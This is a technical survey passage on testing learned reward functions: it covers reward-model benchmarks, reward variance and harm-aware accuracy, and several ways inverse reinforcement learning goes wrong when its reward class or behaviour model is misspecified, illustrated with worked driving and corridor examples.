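K is large if the policies often make transitions that are rare in the distribution used to compute the distance. In the corridor, K is 18 and the bound multiplies the distance by more than 1,600. No policy there can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.006. It still shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments with different dynamics.

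A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that a reward will cause any loss. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and no reward can cause a loss. STARC avoids this problem by holding the environment fixed. Its distances give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the bounds cover every pair of policies, not just optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues found that STARC distances can track this loss much more closely than EPIC distances.

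The true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, so Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by the distances between them. If 40 rewards fall into five tight groups, training one policy per group takes five runs per seed instead of 40. They argue that a large group is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at similar rewards. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a behaviour model or a dataset, because they may also share its errors.

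### Accuracy benchmarks and trained policies

For language models, responses that people or programs have already judged usually substitute for a known reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In the first five areas, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Testing a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes.

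Malik and colleagues compared these benchmark scores with how well the reward models performed in two uses. One is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, without any change to the language model. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen responses, at 0.87.

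They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its scores can only be compared with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong ones, matched to the language model | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
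| Three weak ones, also matched | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five mismatched ones | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Eight of the nine strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, yet the results after PPO were almost equal. The best result, 60.7, came from the reward model that scored 55.5. This may be partly because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over a range of training settings, which can hide differences in how easily a policy can be trained with each reward model.

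Three of the mismatched models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and the other two learned from a different set of prompts. The three Llama-based models scored highest on both the benchmark and best-of-16, but none of them raised the language model's average by more than 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

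### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on how far apart they are. The paper measures this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses that the current language model produces.

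Suppose a language model writes responses A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. B is the best response and C the worst. One reward model scores A, B and C at 0.50, 0.51 and −1, and another scores them at 0.2, 0.8 and −1. Both rank the responses perfectly, but the variance of the scores over the language model's responses is about 0.000025 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Putting the two reward models on a common scale doesn't remove this gap, because the first gives A and B nearly the same score and the language model hardly ever writes C.

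Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 3,600, so this lower limit is about 15 times as high for the first reward model. There is also a proof that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Because the variance also depends on the language model, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

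In the main experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with six reward models, and a larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of data, ranked 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly, and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth was a compressed version of the true reward, with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the higher-variance models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

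This advantage may not last. With longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall as the policy exploits the imperfect reward's errors. High variance also can't make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward.

Small differences in reward don't hinder best-of-n sampling, because it selects the highest-scoring response whatever the margin. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

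### Which ranking errors do harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (April 2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine individual errors. In the simplest version of their model, training raises or lowers a response's log-probability score, or logit, at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the current average reward. Two kinds of error therefore usually do little harm. A wrong score for a very rare response has little effect because π(y) is tiny. A wrong score below the average generally doesn't attract the policy to the response, although it does harm if the response is actually the best one.

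An error in the reward model can even help. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.37 and the best one's at only 0.014, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response's logit rises.

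The same mechanism makes it harmful to give a bad but common response a moderately high score, even if the best response scores higher. The policy may spend a long time producing the bad response before it moves on.

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. A ranking counts as correct if every rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the average of the language model's own responses. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and the average is 0.5. This ranking is wrong by ordinary accuracy but correct by harm-aware accuracy, because the rejected response scores below the average. Harm-aware accuracy is too lenient in such a case if the preferred response is the best available, because training will make that response less likely.

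Harm-aware accuracy was tested by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. It usually predicted the gains in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to rare responses did not consistently help.

### Checking the reasons for a judgement

Some reward models write an explanation before choosing between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On a version of RewardBench 2, RRM-32B chose the correct response 88.5% of the time and Qwen3-14B 87.9%, but a language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

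The models' explanations differed more than their accuracy. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had explanations that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a user's presentation went badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

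Lai and colleagues' fidelity score counts a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the explanation are right. It predicted the trained policies' performance much better than label accuracy did, which is the share of correct choices. But Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' explanations matched them, so the score may partly measure similarity to Gemini. The score also can't be used for reward models that output only a number.

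### How many reward models each correlation rests on

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a benchmark of response pairs in which both responses are good but only one suits a particular user. It compares the benchmark's ranking of reward models with results from best-of-16 and PPO on a language model with half a billion parameters. The table shows the resulting correlations alongside those from the other studies. The PPO figures for RewardBench 2 are derived from its published scores.

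| Study | Predictor | Outcome | Correlation | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 113 |
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | PPO | 0.72 | 17 |
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | PPO, strong matched models | −0.26 | 9 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | True reward gained in one epoch | −0.28 | 6 |
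| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Same | 0.83 | 6 |
| Razin and colleagues | Variance and accuracy averaged | Same | 0.94 | 6 |
| Shang and colleagues | Harm-aware accuracy | True reward gained | below 0.4 | 13 per language model |
| Lai and colleagues | Label accuracy | Trained policy's average score | 0.22 to 0.38 | 7 |
| Lai and colleagues | Fidelity score | Same | 0.92 to 0.96 | 7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Benchmark ranking | Best-of-16 | 0.26 | 6 |
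| Ma and colleagues | Benchmark ranking | PPO | 0.37 | 6 |

Only the first correlation comes from a large sample. The PPO correlation of 0.72 depends heavily on one very bad reward model and falls to 0.21 without it. Razin and colleagues' negative figure for accuracy is due in large part to the perfectly accurate, low-variance model they built to make their point.

The count of seven reward models for Lai and colleagues is inferred from the published scores, which reproduce the label-accuracy correlations when six Qwen3-based models and RRM-32B are included. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. Checking explanations still looks useful, but most of its apparent advantage over checking labels comes from RRM-32B's failure.

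Ma and colleagues use only six reward models, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their correlation of 0.37 is higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of two older personalised benchmarks, but all three could be due to chance. They note that each of their accuracy figures is precise because it uses about a thousand pairs of responses, but more pairs don't make up for the small number of models.

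### A staged test

These results support using cheap tests to discard bad rewards and training policies only for the finalists.

The first stage screens out clear failures, so a ten-point difference between two good reward models shouldn't eliminate either one. Running RewardBench 2 on 40 reward models with 8 billion parameters each takes a little over five hours. For rewards inferred from demonstrations, the equivalent screen checks each reward on held-out comparisons and groups similar rewards by EPIC or STARC distance. This stage can miss a mismatch between the reward model and the language model, as well as errors on types of prompts the benchmark omits.

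The next test is best-of-n sampling, with the language model and prompts that the final training will use. For 500 prompts and n = 16, the language model writes 8,000 responses once, and every remaining reward model scores them all. People or a trusted judge then evaluate the response that each reward model scored highest for each prompt. Once the scores are on a common scale, they can also be used to calculate the reward variance and the averages needed for harm-aware accuracy. In a simulator, the program can apply the same test to trajectories from existing policies.

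In Malik and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n would have ranked the three Llama-based reward models first, although policies trained on them performed poorly. The finalists should therefore include reward models that share the language model's origin, even if their best-of-n scores are slightly lower. Sampling also misses errors on rare responses. If the language model writes a kind of bad response once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 16 samples will include one only 0.16% of the time. Training can make such responses common if the reward model scores them highly.

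The last stage trains policies on perhaps three finalists. With ten-minute runs and five seeds each, this takes two and a half hours, compared with 33 hours for all 40 rewards. The final comparison should use a measure other than the learned reward, and use it at several points during training, because behaviour can get worse while the learned reward keeps rising. Similarly, the BO-IRL robot arm got worse while its fit improved.

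Even this stage can fail to catch a reward that wrongly ranks the states A, C, B, because the trained agent still goes to A. Running the finalists in an altered environment, such as one with A blocked, can expose the error. If two finalists produce the same behaviour but are far apart under EPIC, they differ on situations that the policies never reached. Asking people to compare a few of those situations can show which reward is closer to what people want.

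## Checking whether the set of candidate rewards is too small

Ranking finds the best of the rewards that a search has produced. If the right reward is not among them, even the best one may be badly wrong.

### A driver who avoids left turns

Suppose a driver has two routes to work. Route A takes 10 minutes and has two left turns, and route B takes 11 minutes and has none. The driver dislikes a left turn as much as an extra minute, so A counts as 12 minutes and B as 11. With β = 1, a Boltzmann driver picks B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

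Now suppose the reward class contains only a cost per minute, c, which can't be negative. It predicts

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{-11c}}{e^{-10c} + e^{-11c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{c}}$$

This is never above 0.5, so the best fit is c = 0. The program infers that the driver doesn't care about time, even though each minute lowers the driver's reward by 1.

If the driver takes B on 73 of 100 trips, the log-likelihood is −69.3 for c = 0 and −58.3 for the true reward. The true reward makes the trips about 59,000 times as likely, but the program never makes this comparison because the true reward is outside its class.

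Predictions for other routes can be much worse. Suppose roadworks close A, and the only alternative to B is a 30-minute route without left turns. With c = 0, the program predicts that the driver will take the 30-minute route half the time, but the real driver would take it about once in 180 million trips.

Keeping a full posterior doesn't help. With a uniform prior on c, 95% of the posterior probability is below 0.12 after the 100 trips, and more trips of the same kind move the posterior closer to zero. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods infer which candidate is most likely to be correct without testing whether any of them is.

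### Does limited computation make rewards too simple?

The evidence is indirect because papers describe the rewards researchers used but only sometimes explain why they chose them. Limited computing power could lead researchers to oversimplify the inference by using a reward with few parameters, a crude model of behaviour, or a single best estimate instead of a posterior.

Some evidence supports the effect on parameters. The BO-IRL experiments inferred only two or three parameters, and successor features require a reward that is linear in fixed features. Bobu and colleagues write that a parametrised cost function makes inference tractable but may not be able to express what the person wants. Their robot's model included only three features.

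However, other methods use very large reward classes. The largest Google Maps reward had 360 million parameters, and reward models for language models often have billions. Gradient methods can adjust all the parameters after one planning call, and methods that learn from comparisons can score a reward without planning. Limited computation therefore restricts the number of parameters mainly in methods that search by trial and error and plan for each trial.

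A large model can still leave out something important if it doesn't receive the right inputs. A neural network whose only input is travel time can fit the 100 trips perfectly by assigning a higher reward to an 11-minute trip than to a 10-minute one. It will then predict that the driver also prefers the 11-minute route when neither route has left turns, but the real driver takes the faster one 73% of the time in that case. Similarly, a reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and a response can't represent two users wanting different answers to the same prompt, however many parameters it has.

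The evidence on behaviour models is mixed. In the Google Maps study, replacing the maximum entropy planner with probabilistic ones that need less computation changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the planning horizon in experiments with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Its method, SC-AIRL, trains four policies that share one reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A separate network sets each policy's weight in each state.

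The table compares predictions of people's actions in held-out episodes. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per action, so lower is better.

| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: loss | Highway: accuracy | Highway: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, full horizon | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One short horizon | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| SC-AIRL, horizon depends on the state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
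| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

A short horizon described these people better than a full one, so shortening the horizon doesn't always make the model cruder. Letting the horizon vary improved the description further, but took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per training round as standard AIRL. Someone with limited processor time might use a single horizon and accept a worse model.

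The learned rewards changed much less than the predictions. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of the same method had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.88. The true rewards are unknown, so this agreement doesn't show that either method found them.

Some researchers use a single estimate because a full posterior takes too much computation. Bobu and colleagues, for example, found one too slow for a robot that has to respond to a person's push in real time. Methods such as ValueWalk and Bayesian REX have made posteriors much faster to compute. But using a single estimate doesn't make the set of candidate rewards smaller, and in the left-turn example the full posterior was just as misleading.

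### Other reasons to choose a simple reward

Scarce data can justify a small class even when computation is free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an error bound that separates these influences. Leaving out two terms for the confidence level and the resolution of the class, it is

$$D^2 \ \le\ 2M + \frac{4\log(2N/\delta)}{n} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \cdots$$

Here D is a distance between the expert's behaviour and the fitted behaviour, and M measures how far the best candidate in the class is from the expert. N is the effective number of candidates, n is the number of demonstrations, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The last term, ε_opt, measures how far the search stopped from the best fit. More demonstrations reduce the second term and more computation can reduce the third, but reducing M requires a class that contains a candidate closer to the expert.

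With 1,000 demonstrations, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 0.028 to the bound. The larger class is worthwhile if it lowers M by more than 0.014. In the left-turn example, M is at least 0.11 for the class that only penalizes time, so adding a penalty for turns would easily be worth making the class a thousand times as large.

A shorter planning horizon can also prevent overfitting. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that uses a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's γ₀. With N recorded steps and a largest reward of 1, they prove that the learned policy's loss is at most

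$$\frac{2}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}$$

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the chosen discount. The first term comes from limited data and the second from planning with the wrong discount.

Suppose that any policy might be optimal in a 144-state grid with four actions, γ₀ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. With 100,000 steps, the bound on the loss is 16.4 for γ̂ = 0.9 and 25.7 for the true discount. With a million steps, the bounds are 12.0 and 8.1, so the true discount now has the lower one. No policy can lose more than 20, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting actual losses. Xu and colleagues choose the discount by cross-validation, and their experiments on four tasks support the analysis.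 Lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.9 also halves the number of value-iteration sweeps, so a person who shortens the horizon to save time may get better results for a statistical reason.

Interpretability is another motive. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) argues that because learned reward functions are opaque, it is harder to interpret the language models trained on them and ensure they are safe. A person can inspect a penalty per minute and a penalty per turn much more easily than a network with a billion weights.

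A small class can also reduce ambiguity, as state-only rewards do. We can test whether computation was the constraint by fitting a larger class to a small part of the problem where planning takes little computation, such as one neighbourhood of a road network. If held-out predictions improve there and the reward is still easy to interpret, the original class was probably kept small because of limited computation.

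### Low estimated rationality

Bobu and colleagues use β, the expert's assumed reliability, to detect a missing feature. If no candidate reward explains the expert's behaviour well, the behaviour looks random under every candidate, and the estimate of β is low.

Since behaviour can't separate β from the reward's scale, they fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and infer β together with the vector's direction. In the left-turn example, fixing the penalty for each minute at 1 gives an estimated β of 0, which means completely random choices, because the program accounts for only one of the two things the driver is consistent about.

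In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The program approximated the set of possible movements with 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for random feature weights.

When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, every candidate got a low β. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

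The test can also raise a false alarm. The feature for distance from the table summed the distance along the whole path, so the best movement was to lower the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked unreliable even though the robot had the right feature. It took all 12 demonstrations to identify the correct weights clearly.

When people push the robot during a task, a faster version compares the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

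$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the most efficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. For an arm with seven joints, λ = 1 and a push with a squared effort of 10, β̂ is 3.5 if a squared effort of 9 would have been enough, and 0.5 if 3 would have been enough. The lower value suggests that the person was trying to change something else, such as the angle of the cup.

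In a study with another 12 people, the robot learned less from pushes with a low β̂. Learning less from these pushes significantly reduced its errors when people corrected a feature it didn't know about, and made no significant difference when it knew the feature. β has no universal scale, so the researchers first collected pushes whose purpose they knew and measured the typical β̂ with and without the right feature.

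A low β may also mean that the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) notes that good medical decisions can look poor if the data omit something the doctor saw. Its method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. In the driving example, suppose the radio reported a two-minute delay on route A each morning. A driver who cares only about time would then also choose B 73% of the time. The set of rewards that penalize only travel time would be correct, and the error would be in the recorded travel times.

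### Held-out likelihood and refitting

A model that predicts actions without inferring a reward is a useful baseline for held-out likelihood. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, behaviour cloning had a loss of 0.95 on the crossing task, compared with 1.58 for SC-AIRL. Guessing uniformly among the five actions available to people would give a loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. By this measure, SC-AIRL was the best of the reward-learning methods but hardly better than uniform guessing, even though its most likely action was often correct.

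The gap between 0.95 and 1.58 shows that the people's actions contain regularities that the fitted model misses. It doesn't show whether the cause is the reward class, the behaviour model or incomplete training. Even a small gap would be weak evidence that the reward is correct, because different rewards can predict the same behaviour.

Before refitting with a larger class, a program can screen possible new features without any further planning. In maximum entropy IRL, it compares the feature's count in the demonstrations with the count that the current model predicts. For the 100 trips, the model with c = 0 predicts an average of one left turn per trip, which the program computes by counting left turns in trips it has already simulated. The driver averages 0.54. The standard error under the model is 0.1, so the difference is far too large to be chance.

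Refitting with penalties for both time and turns then raises the log-likelihood from −69.3 to −58.3. An irrelevant parameter would raise it by only about 0.5 on average.

Leaving out a feature doesn't always spoil predictions. When *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) removed one of five features from the reward model in simulated two-player games with ten actions per player, predictions of the players' behaviour still improved as the number of observations grew. But the paper compared the inferred weights with the best ones available for the remaining four features, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method recovered the players' full rewards.

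### Options the person never considered

A behaviour model also includes an assumption about which options the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts because the packet is flashy. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

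They simulated such errors in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava and a goal, with 24 tests of each type. Regret is the true reward lost by using the wrong set of options instead of the correct one. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to make the robot more confident in the right reward.

| Options the robot assumes | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
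|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. When this happens, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, someone chose the better of two long paths through lava, and the robot concluded that they liked both lava and long paths. The mean regret of 2.06 (standard error about 1.3) comes from a few very bad cases, and the median regret was zero for every type of error.

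Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the most harmful type of error less likely. That advice can conflict with saving computation. Ziebart, for example, made the calculation faster by using a fixed set of reasonably good paths, which left out most of the driver's options.

A larger reward class can hide a wrong assumption about which options the driver considered. Suppose the driver has never heard of route A and always chooses B over the 30-minute route. A program that assumes the driver considered all three will infer a huge penalty for left turns to explain why the driver avoids A. The fit is excellent and β isn't low, so asking the driver which routes they know is a better test than checking the fit or β.

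### Which errors in the behaviour model are tolerated

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors leave the inferred reward usable, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

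| Assumed behaviour | Real behaviour that preserves the optimal policies | Real behaviour that preserves the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No other behaviour | None |
| Boltzmann | Every action has some chance, and the best actions are the most likely | Boltzmann with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with any weight on entropy |

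The Boltzmann model therefore works for many patterns of human mistakes if we only need the right optimal policy, as long as the best action in each state remains the most common.

Reward inference is not similarly tolerant of a wrong discount factor or transition model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proved that an arbitrarily small error in either can lead to an inferred reward very far from the true one, as measured by the STARC distance. This holds for almost any behaviour model that is unaffected by shaping or by redistributing reward among possible next states.

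The three-cell corridor shows why. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 but the program uses 0.95. The penalties for stepping left explain the expert's behaviour at either discount. At 0.95, adding 100 × (0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), where Φ is 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. At 0.9, the term that has no effect is 100 × (0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), so the program's term adds a bonus of 5 for every step that ends in cell 1. An agent with the expert's discount would therefore go to cell 1 and stay there.

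The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. A prior that favours small rewards would make such a large shaping term unlikely. Using a smaller reward class can also help, but only if it contains the true reward. For example, if the reward may depend only on the cell, the program that wrongly assumes 0.95 infers rewards of about 0.05, 0 and 0.95, apart from a constant, which are close to the true 0, 0 and 1.

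The same paper shows that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. With β = 1, an expert in cell 2 steps right with probability 0.504 if cell 3 has a reward of 0.01, and 0.498 if the reward is −0.01, so an error of less than one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

Stronger assumptions give more favourable results. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour exactly, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual estimation error. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a more accurate behaviour model reduced errors in the inferred reward.

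A more realistic model does not always solve the problem. Many people discount hyperbolically, which means they care much more about a short delay now than about the same delay later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

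### Is a shortened planning horizon a harmful error?

This depends on how the program shortens the horizon. If it uses a lower discount factor than the expert does, it makes the error in the theorem, so the learned reward is not guaranteed to be right at the expert's discount factor. The bound of Xu and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a policy that uses the learned reward with the shorter horizon.

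Cutting off the plan after a fixed number of steps has a different effect. With a one-step horizon, the extreme case, the reward has to contain everything that makes one action better than another. For the corridor, the program would again infer a penalty for stepping left. This reward can fail for an agent that plans further ahead, even if the controls stay the same, because adding a constant to all the rewards in a cell doesn't change a one-step planner's choices. The program could add 100 to the rewards for both actions in cell 1 without affecting its fit, and an agent with a long horizon would then go to cell 1.

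The limited horizon in Google Maps still includes distant rewards and changes only how randomly the modelled driver chooses, but this can cause an error. In the earlier example of three routes, two of which share their first road, suppose the separate route is better than the others by 0.3. A maximum entropy driver takes it only 40% of the time, because the other road leads to two routes. A program with a horizon of one turn would infer that the shared road leads to the better route.

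A learned reward should be stored with the horizon, discount and behaviour model that produced it. If another agent will use the reward with a longer horizon, it's worth inferring the reward again with that horizon on a small sample and checking whether the best policy changes.

### Why simplicity cannot separate preferences from mistakes

If the behaviour model may be wrong, we can't solve the problem by inferring it from the same data as the reward and choosing the simplest combination that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

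They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The policy is all that an observer can see. Someone who always steps right in the corridor could be any of the following:

- a good planner who wants to be in cell 3
- a planner who does the opposite of what is best and wants to avoid cell 3
- a planner who looks one step ahead and enjoys stepping right
- someone with no preferences whose planner always outputs "step right"

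All four predict the same actions in this corridor, so no amount of data from it can distinguish them. The last two are also about as simple as any explanation can be. Whatever the real planner and reward are, a short program can run them to get the policy, then build either a planner that follows the policy and ignores rewards, or a reward for each action the policy takes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reveal whether the person likes or dislikes cell 3.

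Counting running time as part of complexity doesn't help, because the planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the policy itself. A search that favours fast planning could therefore favour an explanation that gives no information about what the person wants. The result for the one-step planner needs the extra assumption that planners can read the program that computes the reward.

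Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a realistic account of human preferences is more complex than these degenerate ones. They point to the number and variety of human biases and to how much people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that we need assumptions about preferences or rationality that we can't get from behaviour alone. Most IRL methods make such an assumption by fixing the behaviour model. This avoids the degenerate solutions, but the program is still subject to the errors that Skalse and Abate describe.

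### Do larger classes only absorb noise?

A larger class can fit noise and leave even more rewards to choose from, which is one reason to keep the class small. For example, if the class includes penalties for both time and left turns, the driver's 100 trips determine only that the penalty for two left turns is 1 more than the penalty for one minute. Penalties of 1 per minute and 1 per turn fit the trips perfectly, but so do penalties of 0 per minute and 0.5 per turn. The second reward makes the same absurd prediction about the 30-minute route as the original class did.

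But the larger class at least contains the correct reward, and its posterior shows that the time penalty is still unknown, whereas inference with the smaller class gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The remaining ambiguity also shows which new data would be useful, since a few choices between routes that differ only in time would determine the penalty.

Extra flexibility makes a bad class harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues note that a more expressive class can explain each input with some candidate, so it may take many varied inputs before every candidate fails. For example, the network that saw only travel times would pass any held-out test on routes A and B but fail a test that included two routes without turns. Held-out data should therefore include situations that differ from the training data, such as new pairs of routes.

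A penalty on additional parameters, like the one on the edge parameters in Google Maps, can limit how much they fit noise. When data are scarce, it's sensible to start with a few features, screen others by comparing their counts, and add those that improve predictions in new situations. If two classes of rewards predict equally well but lead to different actions, it's better to keep rewards from both and collect data on that difference than to choose the smaller class because it runs faster.
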